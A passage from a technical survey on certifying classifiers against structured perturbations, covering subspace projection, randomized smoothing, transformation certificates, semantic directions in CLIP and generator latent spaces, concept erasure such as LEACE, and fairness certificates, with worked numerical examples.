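As the proof requires, accuracy with projection does not fall when perturbations inside V get larger. For small perturbations, the classifiers with and without projection are almost equally accurate, so projection mainly protects against large perturbations in V.

### Is volume a fair measure?

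A cylinder has no single radius, so Pfrommer and colleagues compare methods by the volume of the certified region. Because the full cylinder has infinite volume, they count only the part inside the cube of valid images, where pixel values run from −1/2 to 1/2. They then compare the median volume over correctly classified images.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: volume | SVHN: accuracy | SVHN: volume |
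|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and smoothing | 85.8% | 10^−3175 | 91.4% | 10^−1578 |
| Plain smoothing (ball) | 87.8% | 10^−4377 | 92.6% | 10^−4280 |
| ANCER (ellipsoid) | 87.4% | 10^−3881 | 91.2% | 10^−4031 |

ANCER fits a differently shaped noise distribution to each image. Pfrommer and colleagues ran it without the correction that makes its certificates valid, so its figures are higher than a corrected version could reach. Projection's figures were still 706 and 2,453 orders of magnitude higher.

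They defend volume as the natural measure of an irregular region's size, and earlier work on such regions also used it. But in high dimensions, a very large gain in volume can be a modest gain per dimension. Spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, the gain of 1,202 orders of magnitude over plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 is a factor of 2.5 per dimension. On SVHN it is a factor of 7.6. All of the gain comes from the region's length along V, since the radii on CIFAR-10 were about the same with and without projection.

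The reported volume is also almost independent of the certified radius. Pfrommer and colleagues could not compute the volume exactly, so they proved a lower bound. Let m = d − k be the number of directions kept, and let c be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. Let t be the smallest number for which some shift of x along V has all its pixel values between −t and t. For any r that is at most R and at most 1/2 − t, the volume is at least

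c · rᵐ · (1 − 2r − 2t)ᵏ.

A larger r makes the ball across V wider but leaves less room in the cube along V. The best r is the smaller of R and m(1 − 2t)/(2d). With t = 0.4, a value they treat as typical for images, and the CIFAR-10 settings, this gives r = 0.015. The bound is then about 10^−3160, close to the reported median, and would be the same whether the certified radius were 0.02 or 2.

Volume can also fail to reflect the protection a user wants. Suppose a builder removes only uniform brightness from CIFAR-10 images and certifies a radius of 0.5 in the directions orthogonal to it. The certificate then covers every uniform change in brightness, but its volume inside the cube is at most about 2,500 times that of a ball with the same radius. That increase of about three orders of magnitude is negligible next to one of 1,202 orders.

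Volume also does not penalise a classifier for discarding useful information, so accuracy must be checked as well. Accuracy constrained the choice of V here. When Pfrommer and colleagues removed random directions instead of low-variance ones, they kept 1,500 directions rather than 450 to obtain comparable accuracy, and the certificates were generally worse. Reporting V, R and the classifier's accuracy separately is more informative than reporting a volume that merges V and R. Checking a particular perturbation δ against the certificate is also easy, because it requires only the length of Qδ, whereas computing t for the volume bound took 16 to 19 seconds per image and needed too much memory for ImageNet.

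### More noise in fewer dimensions

A builder can also use the smaller space to add stronger noise, as in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020). Noise has a length of about σ√d when added in all d directions, but only about σ√m when added in m directions. If nearly all of the image lies in those m directions, the builder can multiply σ by up to √(d/m) without making the noise longer, relative to the image, than it was in all d directions. The certified radius for a given p grows by the same factor.

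For CIFAR-10, Awasthi and colleagues kept the 200 leading principal components of each colour channel, out of 1,024, which allows a factor of up to about 2.3. In their experiments, using about half of the allowed increase gave much higher certified accuracy at large radii with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. They compared their networks with the best earlier method, which combined smoothing with training on attacked images. Certifying at least 35% of test images correctly at a radius of 1 reduced accuracy on unaltered images to about 50% with the earlier method and about 65% with theirs. The earlier method was better at very small radii, because discarding components slightly reduces accuracy.

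Awasthi and colleagues report only the radius of a ball. But their smoothed classifier also receives only the projected image, so its certified region is a cylinder, which is larger than the ball they report.

The projection can also help when an attacker may change every pixel by up to some amount. Such a change can have length √d times that amount, so a radius R normally certifies only R/√d per pixel. After projection onto m directions, √d is replaced by the length of the longest residual that changes of at most 1 per pixel can produce. This length lies between √m and √d, depending on the directions. If uniform brightness is the direction removed and the number of pixels is even, the length is still √d, because a pattern of equally many +1s and −1s has an average of zero and Q leaves it unchanged. Removing a few directions therefore gives no reliable gain against this attacker. Awasthi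 and colleagues looked for low-rank subspaces where the length is small. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they developed a fast algorithm for an upper bound, which is enough for a sound certificate.

### Noise along the known directions

A builder who has to keep brightness in the input can average over small changes in it. The builder draws k random coefficients a, each normal with standard deviation σ, and runs h on x + Ba. If the real change is Bα, the noisy copies become

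x + Bα + Ba = x + B(α + a).

The change only moves the centre of the noise from 0 to α, so the smoothing argument applies in the k-dimensional space of coefficients. Therefore g returns the same label for every α of length less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

With brightness noise of σ = 0.2, the four-pixel classifier answers A as long as the random shift is at least −0.3, so p = Φ(1.5) = 0.933 and the certified range is 0.3 in either direction. This range is exact for darkening, since the label flips at −0.3. It is too cautious for brightening, which the classifier tolerates in any amount, but p alone is not enough to establish that. In a large image, independent noise in each pixel could certify only a tiny fraction of such a shift.

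The number of noisy copies needed for a given confidence doesn't depend on k. This is an advantage over splitting a box of coefficients into smaller boxes, whose number can grow very quickly with k. But the certified region is a ball, and the corners of a box get farther from its center as k grows. With 16 coefficients between −0.06 and 0.06, each corner is 0.24 from the center, so covering the box with σ = 0.1 requires p to be above 0.992.

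Noise along V gives no protection against a residual. A builder who wants both can use noise with one standard deviation, σ₁, inside V and another, σ₂, across it. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation turns this into the ordinary case, so the certified region is the ellipsoid where

(‖Pδ‖/σ₁)² + (‖Qδ‖/σ₂)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

With σ₁ = 0.4, σ₂ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, it reaches 0.51 along V and 0.13 across it.

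### Brightness, contrast and blur in TSS

The argument for noise along V relies on two shifts adding up to a single shift, because the deployed system never receives the original x and can only add noise to an image that has already changed. *TSS* calls a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with some other parameter, and certifies robustness to several such transformations.

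Brightness is the simplest, because the parameters just add. Contrast and brightness together are harder. *TSS* writes the change as eᵘ(x + b), where b is the brightness shift and eᵘ the contrast factor. Following it with a second change (u′, b′) gives

e^(u+u′) · (x + b + e^(−u)b′).

The contrast parameters add up, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness shift. If the system adds noise with standard deviation σ to u and τ to b, a contrast change of u therefore alters the effective brightness noise from τ to e^(−u)τ. The proof first lowers p to a value p′ that allows for this. For an increase in contrast,

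p′ = 2(1 − Φ(eᵘΦ⁻¹(1 − p/2))).

With two classes, the change (u, b) is then harmless if

√((u/σ)² + (eᵘb/τ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p′).

Suppose σ and τ are both 0.3, and someone raises the contrast by a factor of 1.35 (u = 0.3) and shifts the brightness by b = 0.3. The left side is 1.68. If p = 0.99, then p′ = 0.987 and the right side is 2.21, so the certificate holds. If p = 0.95, the right side is 1.49, so the certificate does not hold. The composition rule fails if a camera cuts off pixel values at 0 or 1 after the first change, so the proof does not cover images where that happens.

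Gaussian blur is also resolvable, with its squared radius as the parameter. Because blur can only increase, noise that takes only positive values can give a stronger certificate. Suppose the system blurs each copy by a random amount drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. An extra blur of α multiplies the density of any blur level by at most e^α, so the labels other than A, which together had a probability of at most 1 − p, now have at most e^α(1 − p). This stays below 1/2 when α < ln(1/(2(1 − p))). For p = 0.9 the limit is 1.61, compared with 1.28 from the formula for normal noise with the same variance.

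### Rotation in TSS

Rotation is not resolvable because a computer has to interpolate between pixels when it rotates an image, so two turns of 15° do not give the same image as one turn of 30°. *TSS* therefore adds ordinary noise to every pixel and uses it to certify balls that cover the curve of rotated images. It rotates the image by a series of sampled angles, certifies a radius around each result, and computes an upper bound on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If every radius exceeds this bound and every ball has the same label, the prediction is certified for the whole range of angles.

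In the ring of eight pixels from the section on perturbation directions, two rotated versions of an image with one bright patch are 4 sin(θ/2) apart when their angles differ by θ. Balls of radius 0.641 centred at 10 evenly spaced angles therefore cover the full circle. With three patches, the image changes three times as fast with the angle, so covering the circle with the same balls takes 30 angles. Real images require many more. For CIFAR-10, *TSS* used 556 angles and bounded the distances between them with a Lipschitz constant and a finer grid of 200 points in each gap, which took under two seconds per image.

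Running the classifier on up to 10,000 noisy copies at each angle takes far longer. *TSS* reduces this work by stopping at each angle as soon as the certified radius is large enough, and by skipping an image's remaining angles once one fails.

In 2021, *TSS* became the first method to certify a substantial share of ImageNet photographs against such changes. The table shows its results on 500 test images at 99.9% confidence, alongside the accuracy of the same classifier and an ordinary network under the strongest attack tried.

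| Change | *TSS*: certified | *TSS*: under attack | Ordinary network: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly. For brightness, certified accuracy is within half a point of accuracy under attack, so better proofs could add almost nothing. For rotation, however, the ordinary network withstood the attacks about as well as the smoothed one, which the noise had made less accurate. Smoothing therefore provided a proof of robustness to rotation but little or no improvement in accuracy under attack.

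On CIFAR-10, *TSS* certified 70.6% of images for rotations of up to 10°. Super-DeepG certified 65% with a different network, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that smoothing no longer has a large advantage on small images.

### Larger radii inside a subspace from the gradient

If a classifier has already been smoothed with noise in every pixel, the radius R is also valid for perturbations in V, but it is usually pessimistic. R is calculated for a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and the classifier may be much more sensitive to changes outside V than to changes inside it.

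*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, uses the gradient of the smoothed classifier to rule out some of these worst cases. The gradient points in the direction in which the probability of the predicted class rises fastest. If its projection onto V is small, no classifier that matches the measured probability and gradient can have a boundary close to x and facing V. The certified radius inside V then depends on p and on the lengths of the gradient and its projection onto V.

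For a linear classifier, these quantities determine the boundary completely. With exact values, the method would certify the four-pixel classifier against perturbations in V up to length 0.6, the true distance to the boundary, instead of 0.173. The gain is smaller for networks because they are not linear.

Estimating the full gradient from noisy labels would take about 10 billion samples for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. Mohapatra and colleagues avoided this by estimating only the two lengths, and the length inside V depends on the dimension k instead of d. They used 200,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. In their test, V contained all changes to the red channel, a third of the dimensions. Certified accuracy inside V rose considerably, but the radius in all directions barely improved. The gain required no new training because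 they reused networks trained by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

For large changes in brightness, adding noise along the perturbation subspace V is much more effective than adding independent noise to each pixel. Brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 typically moves a 224 by 224 colour image an L2 distance of about 78, whereas the radii certified with per-pixel noise are based on a standard deviation of at most 1 in each pixel.

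### Symmetries built into the model

Some classifiers ignore certain changes to their input by design. For example, a network that identifies a molecule from the positions of its atoms should give the same answer however the molecule is moved or rotated. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* shows how to use such an invariance to enlarge a certificate against other perturbations.

Suppose g assigns the same label to every input in a region around x and is invariant under a group of transformations. If some transformation in the group moves a perturbed input x′ into the region, then g assigns that label to x′ too, because the transformation does not change g's output. The region can therefore be enlarged to include every input that the group can move into it.

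Shifts of an entire point cloud in space form a three-dimensional perturbation subspace. The enlarged region contains every perturbation whose length is below R after subtracting the average displacement of the points. Projection gives the same cylinder when Q subtracts this average. For rotations, one rotates the changed cloud to best match the original and measures the remaining difference. For example, a quarter turn of two points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is a perturbation of length 2. If one of the points also moves by 0.1, the best match leaves a difference of at most 0.1, well within a radius of 0.641.

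The symmetry has to hold for the smoothed classifier g, and it does not always carry over from h. It does for shifts, rotations, reflections and reorderings of the points, because adding the noise before or after any of these gives the same distribution. It may not for scaling. Even if h gives x and 2x the same label, g may not, because noise of a fixed size disturbs 2x only half as much in relative terms. For a sensor with a gain error, taking logarithms before adding noise avoids this problem by turning scaling into a shift.

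The enlarged region is not always the largest that one can prove. The formula for R allows for a flat boundary, but a classifier with such a boundary generally isn't invariant under rotation, so excluding that case can give a rotation-invariant classifier a stronger certificate. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* derives the best possible certificates for shifts and rotations, and finds that the simpler rule of enlarging the region is a good approximation when the noise is small. For a subspace V, the simpler rule is optimal because the worst case for a residual Qδ is a boundary perpendicular to Qδ, and a classifier with that boundary is invariant along V.

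### The cost of sampling

Smoothing multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. Pfrommer and colleagues used a million noisy copies per image for their final CIFAR-10 and SVHN results. *TSS* took between 200 and 2,000 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph on one graphics card.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a substitute for the ordinary smoothing certificate that takes less computation. It can be as simple as accepting a prediction when the network's highest score exceeds a threshold, which the builder sets using a sample of unlabelled inputs. Unlike an ordinary smoothing certificate, it assumes that future inputs, before any perturbation, come from the same distribution as that sample. The guarantee may therefore no longer hold if the camera or the surroundings change.

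They tested the method on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Images certified | Network runs per image | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 | for each image |
| Substitute only | 56.1% | 51 | on average |
| Substitute, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 | on average |

The substitute takes one run, but the label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the whole process reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 39 rather than 2,000. Using smoothing after a rejection recovers the lost certificates but lowers that factor to 2.4.

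Placing a network with a known Lipschitz constant after the projection Q gives a guarantee for each image without sampling, and also gives a cylinder. This usually lowers accuracy. In the comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing correctly classified and certified 56.1% of the ImageNet images, while a deterministic method from 2023 did so for 35.0%, with a single run on a slightly different network.

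## Certificates for semantic directions inside a model's representation

Some changes to an image, such as making a dumpling more triangular or a photograph softer in style, have no known formula in terms of pixels. To certify a classifier against them, researchers usually describe them as directions in an embedding space, the space of vectors that a trained network (the encoder) computes from its inputs. The geometry of this space can be simple enough that a certificate takes a few lines of trigonometry. But the certificate is a proof about embeddings, and it covers real images only if changing an image moves its embedding as assumed.

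### Rotating an embedding within a plane

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies models such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders produce vectors of length 1 in the same space. To classify an image with embedding z, the model embeds a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a gyoza", as a vector u and picks the class with the largest inner product z·u. The margin of class A over class B is therefore z·(u_A − u_B), which is linear in z.

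The user describes a change with two prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two prompts span a plane, which serves as the perturbation subspace V with k = 2. The method then works as follows:

1. Let e₁ be the first prompt's embedding, and let e₂ be the unit vector in the plane that is perpendicular to e₁ and on the second prompt's side.
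2. Split the image embedding into Pz, its part in the plane, and Qz, the rest. Let r be the length of Pz.
3. Rotate the part in the plane and keep the rest fixed, which gives r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + Qz.

The rotated vector still has length 1. The rotation starts at the image's own angle in the plane and ends at the angle of the second prompt or of a reference photograph. Inserting the rotated vector into the margin gives

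a·cos φ + b·sin φ + c,

where a = r e₁·(u_A − u_B), b = r e₂·(u_A − u_B) and c = Qz·(u_A − u_B).

Suppose a = 0.30, b = −0.40 and c = 0.10. The first two terms combine into 0.5 cos(φ + 53.1°), so the margin is zero when cos(φ + 53.1°) = −0.2, which happens at φ = 48.4° and φ = −154.7°. If the image starts at 0° and the second prompt lies at 60°, the margin starts at 0.40 and the label stays the same up to 48.4°, or 81% of the way. If c were larger than 0.5, the margin would always be positive, so no rotation in this plane could flip the decision.

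With more classes, the method solves this equation for every pair, sorts the roots and determines the label between each root and the next. Each pair has at most two roots in a full rotation, so 100 classes give at most 9,900 angles to check. In exact arithmetic, the result is sound and complete for the modelled rotation. Yang and colleagues tested a photograph of gyoza and found that the label stayed the same for the first 77% of the rotation towards "triangular", then became "samosa", while the rotation towards "on a plate" never changed the label.

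A real image's embedding may not lie exactly on the modelled path. If it is within δ of the path, the margin differs by at most δ times the length of u_A − u_B. If that length is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the margin in the example must exceed 0.08, so the certificate ends at 39.2° instead of 48.4°. Between 39.2° and 58.0°, the classifier could choose either class.

### Moving through a generator's latent space

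The rotation certificate needs no training data for each new change, but its proof includes no analysis of the image encoder. Earlier methods put a generative network in front of the classifier and analyse both. The generator turns a latent vector into an image, so a line in its latent space produces a continuous series of images.

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) encodes a portrait and its mirror image as two latent vectors and connects them with a straight line. The images generated along this line show the head at intermediate angles. Exact line analysis applies because the input is a line segment, but the generator bends the segment into so many pieces that the analysis often ran out of memory. The paper's method, ApproxLine, replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes and keeps the longer pieces exact.

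ApproxLine also records what share of the original line each piece or box represents. If a box representing 60% of the line lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, the classifier is right on at least 60% of the line. Ordinary zonotopes proved nothing in this comparison. A zonotope is convex, so one that contains both portraits also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like two overlaid faces.

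Mirman and colleagues tested a generator with 74,128 units followed by a network with 24,676 units that detects 40 facial attributes. For 100 pairs of portraits, ApproxLine bounded the average share of the line with unchanged attributes to within 0.002, in under 30 seconds per pair. For one mirrored portrait, it proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same all along the line. For a line that added a moustache, ApproxLine proved this for 30 attributes. The attribute "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that line, but these bounds don't show whether the detector was wrong on the rest.

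A line between two latent vectors may pass through images that nobody intended to include. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that the line between an image and a copy rotated by 30° may contain one rotated by 90°. Their method, GCERT, retrains the generator to meet two requirements:

- Independence: each direction changes one property, such as whether the eyes are open, and leaves the others alone.
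- Continuity: distances between images stay within a constant factor of the distances between their latent vectors, so a small step cannot cause a sudden jump.

GCERT finds the directions by measuring how the generator's output responds to small changes in the latent vector and applying a singular value decomposition to the result. If both requirements hold, one segment contains every allowed change and nothing else, so a complete verifier can decide the claim. Yuan and colleagues report that, for geometric changes such as rotation, their description of the changed images is about 60% tighter than the best earlier one.

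The proof of completeness depends on requirements that are hard to check. The latent directions are exactly perpendicular, but this doesn't guarantee that moving along the direction for eyes visibly changes only the eyes. The continuity requirement uses a distance between the meanings of images, and Yuan and colleagues have no formula for that distance. They also state that GCERT cannot certify changes missing from the generator's training data. If all the training faces had closed eyes, someone would have to retrain the generator on faces with open eyes before GCERT could certify that change.

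### Flipping named concepts

In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed robustness certificates for changes to named concepts, such as visible attributes of a bird. Their generator has a layer in which each concept is either present or absent, so they could flip a concept and generate the resulting image. They compared an ordinary classifier with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the class.

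Both certificates use randomized smoothing. Gaussian noise in the latent vector gives a certified radius, and random concept flips give a certified number of flips. Suppose there are two classes, each concept flips with probability 0.2, and class A wins the vote with probability p = 0.95. In the worst case, the classifier outputs A whenever one particular concept keeps its original state, which accounts for 0.8 of the probability. The other 0.15 comes from images where that concept has flipped. If an attacker flips the concept before the random flips, the probability of its original state falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the probability of the other state rises fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability of A becomes 0.2 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.8, so A still wins. The same calculation certifies one flip whenever p exceeds 0.875.

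The table shows average certified radii on images of 200 bird species, with 15 concepts, and of ten everyday categories, with 18.

| Images and type of noise | Ordinary classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, latent noise with σ = 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| Birds, each concept flipped with probability 10% | 0.002 flips | 0.001 flips |
| Everyday categories, latent noise with σ = 0.10 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
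| Everyday categories, each concept flipped with probability 10% | 1.83 flips | 1.82 flips |

For birds, almost no certificate covers even one flip. This fits the results without smoothing, where flipping one randomly chosen concept changed 43% of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 45% of the bottleneck model's. On the everyday categories, the number of noisy copies limits some of the results. With 1,000 copies and a flip probability of 5%, the method can certify at most one flip for any classifier, and both models reached that limit.

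Class similarity affects robustness more than the bottleneck does. When Zhang and colleagues added five dissimilar classes to the everyday categories, both models still classified every image correctly at a flip probability of 20%. When they added five similar classes instead, accuracy fell to 86.0% for the ordinary classifier and 88.9% for the bottleneck model. Naming the concepts therefore isn't enough to make the decisions robust. A classification counted as correct if it matched the label that both models gave before smoothing. All the test images came from the generator, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results may differ on real photographs.

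### Erasing a concept

A builder can also remove a concept from the embedding, much as engineers remove telephone effects from voice recordings. Concept erasure methods, however, usually aim to stop a later classifier from recovering the concept. Iterative nullspace projection (Ravfogel et al., 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the classifier's weight vector out of the embedding. It repeats both steps until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

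Suppose an embedding has two entries, and two equally common groups have averages (2, 1) and (−2, −1). Within each group, the entries vary independently and normally, with variances 4 and 1. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2) and identifies the group with 92% accuracy. Projecting out that direction leaves only 2x₁ − x₂. Its group averages are 3 and −3, so a second classifier still reaches 77% accuracy. A second projection removes 2x₁ − x₂ too, which leaves nothing of the embedding.

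RLACE (2022) instead searches for a projection of limited rank that defeats the best linear predictor. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes this search as an adversarial game. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, replaced the search with a formula. It is designed to achieve linear guardedness, which means that for any convex loss, such as the logistic loss, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. This holds exactly when the embedding has zero covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, this means that the two groups have the same average embedding.

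Let μ be the average embedding and Σ its covariance matrix. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the LEACE map as

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ).

Read from right to left, the formula first centres the embedding and rescales it so that its features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. P then projects onto the rescaled difference between the group averages, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling before the result is subtracted from x. In the two-entry example, this leaves the combination 0.5x₁ − x₂, whose average is zero in both groups. LEACE changes the embedding less, in expected squared distance, than any other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves guardedness. If the features are already centred, uncorrelated and of variance 1, LEACE is the ordinary projection Q. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, one common way of removing a concept while steering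 a generative model is identical to LEACE.

Guardedness doesn't rule out every way of recovering the concept. Suppose a score is always 0 in group B, while in group A it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so the score is guarded. But predicting B whenever the score is above −0.5 correctly labels all of B and two-thirds of A, which gives 83% accuracy if the groups are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns about using a linear score to rank examples. A nonlinear classifier can also use differences in spread or shape between the groups.

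### Guardedness and invariance are separate claims

Linear guardedness is a property of a whole population, while exact invariance describes what happens when any single input shifts along V. A classifier that receives only LEACE's output has both properties on the population used to compute μ and Σ. In the example, a shift along (2, 1) leaves 0.5x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so V is the line through the two group averages.

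Invariance can hold without guardedness. After the first round of nullspace projection, every classifier that uses the result is exactly invariant along (1, 2), but a linear classifier can still identify the group with 77% accuracy. Similarly, if the population changes because a new camera moves the group averages apart in another direction, LEACE's output is no longer guarded, but shifts along V still cannot affect it.

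Guardedness can also hold without invariance. Oracle LEACE, a variant that uses the true concept label of each input, subtracts (2, 1) from every member of the first group and adds it to every member of the second, so both averages become zero. But if an input shifts by t(2, 1) and keeps its concept label, the output shifts by the same amount, which may flip a later decision.

Neither property shows how the embedding of a photograph changes when the person in it puts on glasses. Glasses might move the embedding by a different vector for each person, while LEACE removes only the difference between the average embeddings of people with and without glasses. A guarantee for individuals has to describe the changed versions of each input.

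### Fairness between similar individuals

A classifier is individually fair if it treats similar people alike. LCIFR, which Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues published in 2020, certifies this for data such as loan applications, using a similarity rule that the user writes first. For example, the rule might count two applicants as similar if they differ only in recorded sex and in age by at most two years.

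The organisation that holds the data trains an encoder to give similar applicants nearby embeddings. For each applicant, a solver then proves that the embeddings of all similar applicants lie within δ of that applicant's embedding in every coordinate. Another organisation can train a classifier on the embeddings without knowing the rule that defines similarity. It only has to prove that changes of up to δ per coordinate do not alter the decision.

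Suppose δ = 0.1 and the classifier's score is 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the entries of the embedding. Similar applicants' scores differ by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. An applicant whose score is 0.5 above the threshold therefore gets the same decision as every similar applicant. Unlike the rotation certificate, this proof includes the encoder, so it applies to the original applications.

A rule for which people count as similar is easy to write for a table with a column for age, but not for photographs. LASSI, which Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues published in 2022, uses a generator to define similarity. Two people are similar if their latent vectors differ only along a direction for an attribute such as skin tone, and by no more than a chosen limit. LASSI smooths the encoder to bound the distance between their embeddings, and smooths the classifier to obtain a certified radius around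 the embedding.

If the first bound is 0.4 and the radius is 0.64, the classifier treats everyone in the set alike. Both numbers come from random sampling, so their error probabilities add up. If each is 0.1%, the combined guarantee has at least 99.8% confidence. It also depends on the generator, because a direction that changes both skin tone and hairstyle defines the wrong set of similar people. (Another approach defines similarity by a sensitive subspace, which an auditor can search for pairs of people whom the classifier treats differently.)

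### Do real images move as the proofs assume?

Yang and colleagues tested their modelled rotation against sequences of images. For pets, flowers and food, they used multimodal language models to generate images showing gradual changes, such as a samosa becoming rounder, and discarded flawed results. They also assembled sequences of real photographs from eight datasets. They fitted a circular arc to the CLIP embeddings of each sequence, computed the share of the arc on which the label stayed the same, and compared it with the share on the modelled rotation.

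The table shows the average difference between the two shares, in percentage points, for some of the tests. The baseline applies exact line analysis to a straight pixel blend between the first and last images.

| Images and change | Pixel blend | Text prompts only | With a reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pets, texture | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Generated food, colour | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
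| Real cars, viewpoint | 31.7 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Real aircraft, viewpoint | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Real aircraft, background | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

Yang and colleagues' method consistently beats the baseline when it uses a reference image. They claim this for the method in general, but the version with text alone did slightly worse in at least three tests, two of which are in the table. The baseline is also weak for changes in shape or viewpoint, because blending two photographs produces double images that no camera would record.

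The comparison has other weaknesses as evidence about real images. The label can hold over the same share of two paths but change in different places. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences are zero only because the label never changed on the reference arc. For the real sequences, they grouped photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by similarity to the prompts and chose the images by hand, so CLIP helped select the evidence for a claim about CLIP itself.

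They offer further evidence that embeddings behave as assumed:

- Modelled paths were closer to the fitted arcs than the paths of pixel blends were.
- Replacing words in a prompt with synonyms changed its embedding only slightly.
- Prompts often had a similar order whether ranked by similarity to an image or to the prompt that best matched it, though the agreement varied between images.
- Photographs from two classes could be ordered along a single direction, with the share of the second class rising steadily.

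The last test supports using directions in general, but its directions come from average image embeddings, not text prompts. It also compares photographs of different objects, whereas a certificate concerns a change to one object.

The most direct check would be to measure δ for real changes. Yang and colleagues left this for future work because it would need more annotation, and chose values of δ themselves. They sampled embeddings within each chosen distance and found that almost all certified labels stayed the same. This agrees with the proof, but the samples are not embeddings of real changed images.

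The tolerance can be very small. Suppose an image's inner product is 0.30 with its own class prompt and 0.25 with the closest rival, and the two prompts have an inner product of 0.8. The margin is 0.05 and the prompts are 0.63 apart, so the certificate holds only for δ up to about 0.08. In the gyoza example, the real photograph nearest to the end of the rotation towards "triangular" had an inner product of 0.92 with the modelled embedding, which is a distance of 0.4. This distance shows how far the end of the modelled path can be from the nearest real image in the dataset, but it does not measure δ, because the photograph shows a samosa rather than the same gyoza reshaped.

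Yang and colleagues define δ as a bound on the distance between matching image and text embeddings, which makes the problem worse. In CLIP, a matching pair often has an inner product of only about 0.3, which is a distance of 1.18. Yet the method cannot certify anything once δ reaches 1, because the margin cannot exceed the distance between the two class prompts. The distance relevant to the certificate is the one between a real changed image and the modelled path, which may be much smaller.

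Work on text has the same gap. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, estimate the directions in which paraphrasing moves a language model's internal state, and project them out. But they describe the split between meaning and wording as local and approximate, so a new paraphrase may also move the state in directions that the projection keeps.

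## When the perturbation leaves the modelled subspace

A perturbation δ can have a component outside the modelled subspace V, as when a paraphrase moves a language model's state in directions the projection keeps. Exact invariance along V makes the component inside V, Pδ, harmless at any length, but it gives no guarantee for the residual Qδ, which needs a separate certificate.

The two guarantees combine easily because an exactly invariant classifier has the form f(x) = g(Qx), so it gives x + δ the label g(Qx + Qδ). If g provably keeps its label at Qx for every residual Qδ shorter than R, then f keeps its label at x for every δ with ‖Qδ‖ < R, and the certified region is again a cylinder. A longer residual may still be harmless, but the certificate does not cover it. The certificate's practical protection therefore depends on how quickly real changes produce residuals of length R.

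### Brightening an image until it clips

Clipping at 0 pushed a darkening of the four-pixel image (0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4) out of V. Clipping at 1 does the same to a brightening if the camera records every value above 1 as 1. After projection, the classifier has weights (0.75, 0.75, −1.25, −0.25), a threshold of 0.4 and a radius R of 0.181.

Brightening by 0.4 should give (1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.8), but the first pixel stops at 1. The actual perturbation is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), with an average of 0.35. Subtracting the average leaves the residual (−0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), which has length 0.173.

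| Brightening | Recorded image | Length of residual | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.4 | (1, 1, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.173 | 0.55 | A |
| 0.6 | (1, 1, 0.8, 1) | 0.332 | 0.25 | B |

At a brightening of 0.4, the residual is still inside the radius, so the certificate guarantees the answer A. At 0.6 it is well outside, and the score relative to the threshold has fallen from 0.3 to −0.15. The answer flips at 0.5, but the certificate holds only up to about 0.41 because it allows for the worst residual of each length, and the residual from clipping is slightly less harmful than that.

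The original classifier, without the projection, would output A at all of these brightness levels. This does not count in its favour, because it also outputs A for a completely white image. The projected classifier relies on differences between pixels, which clipping erases.

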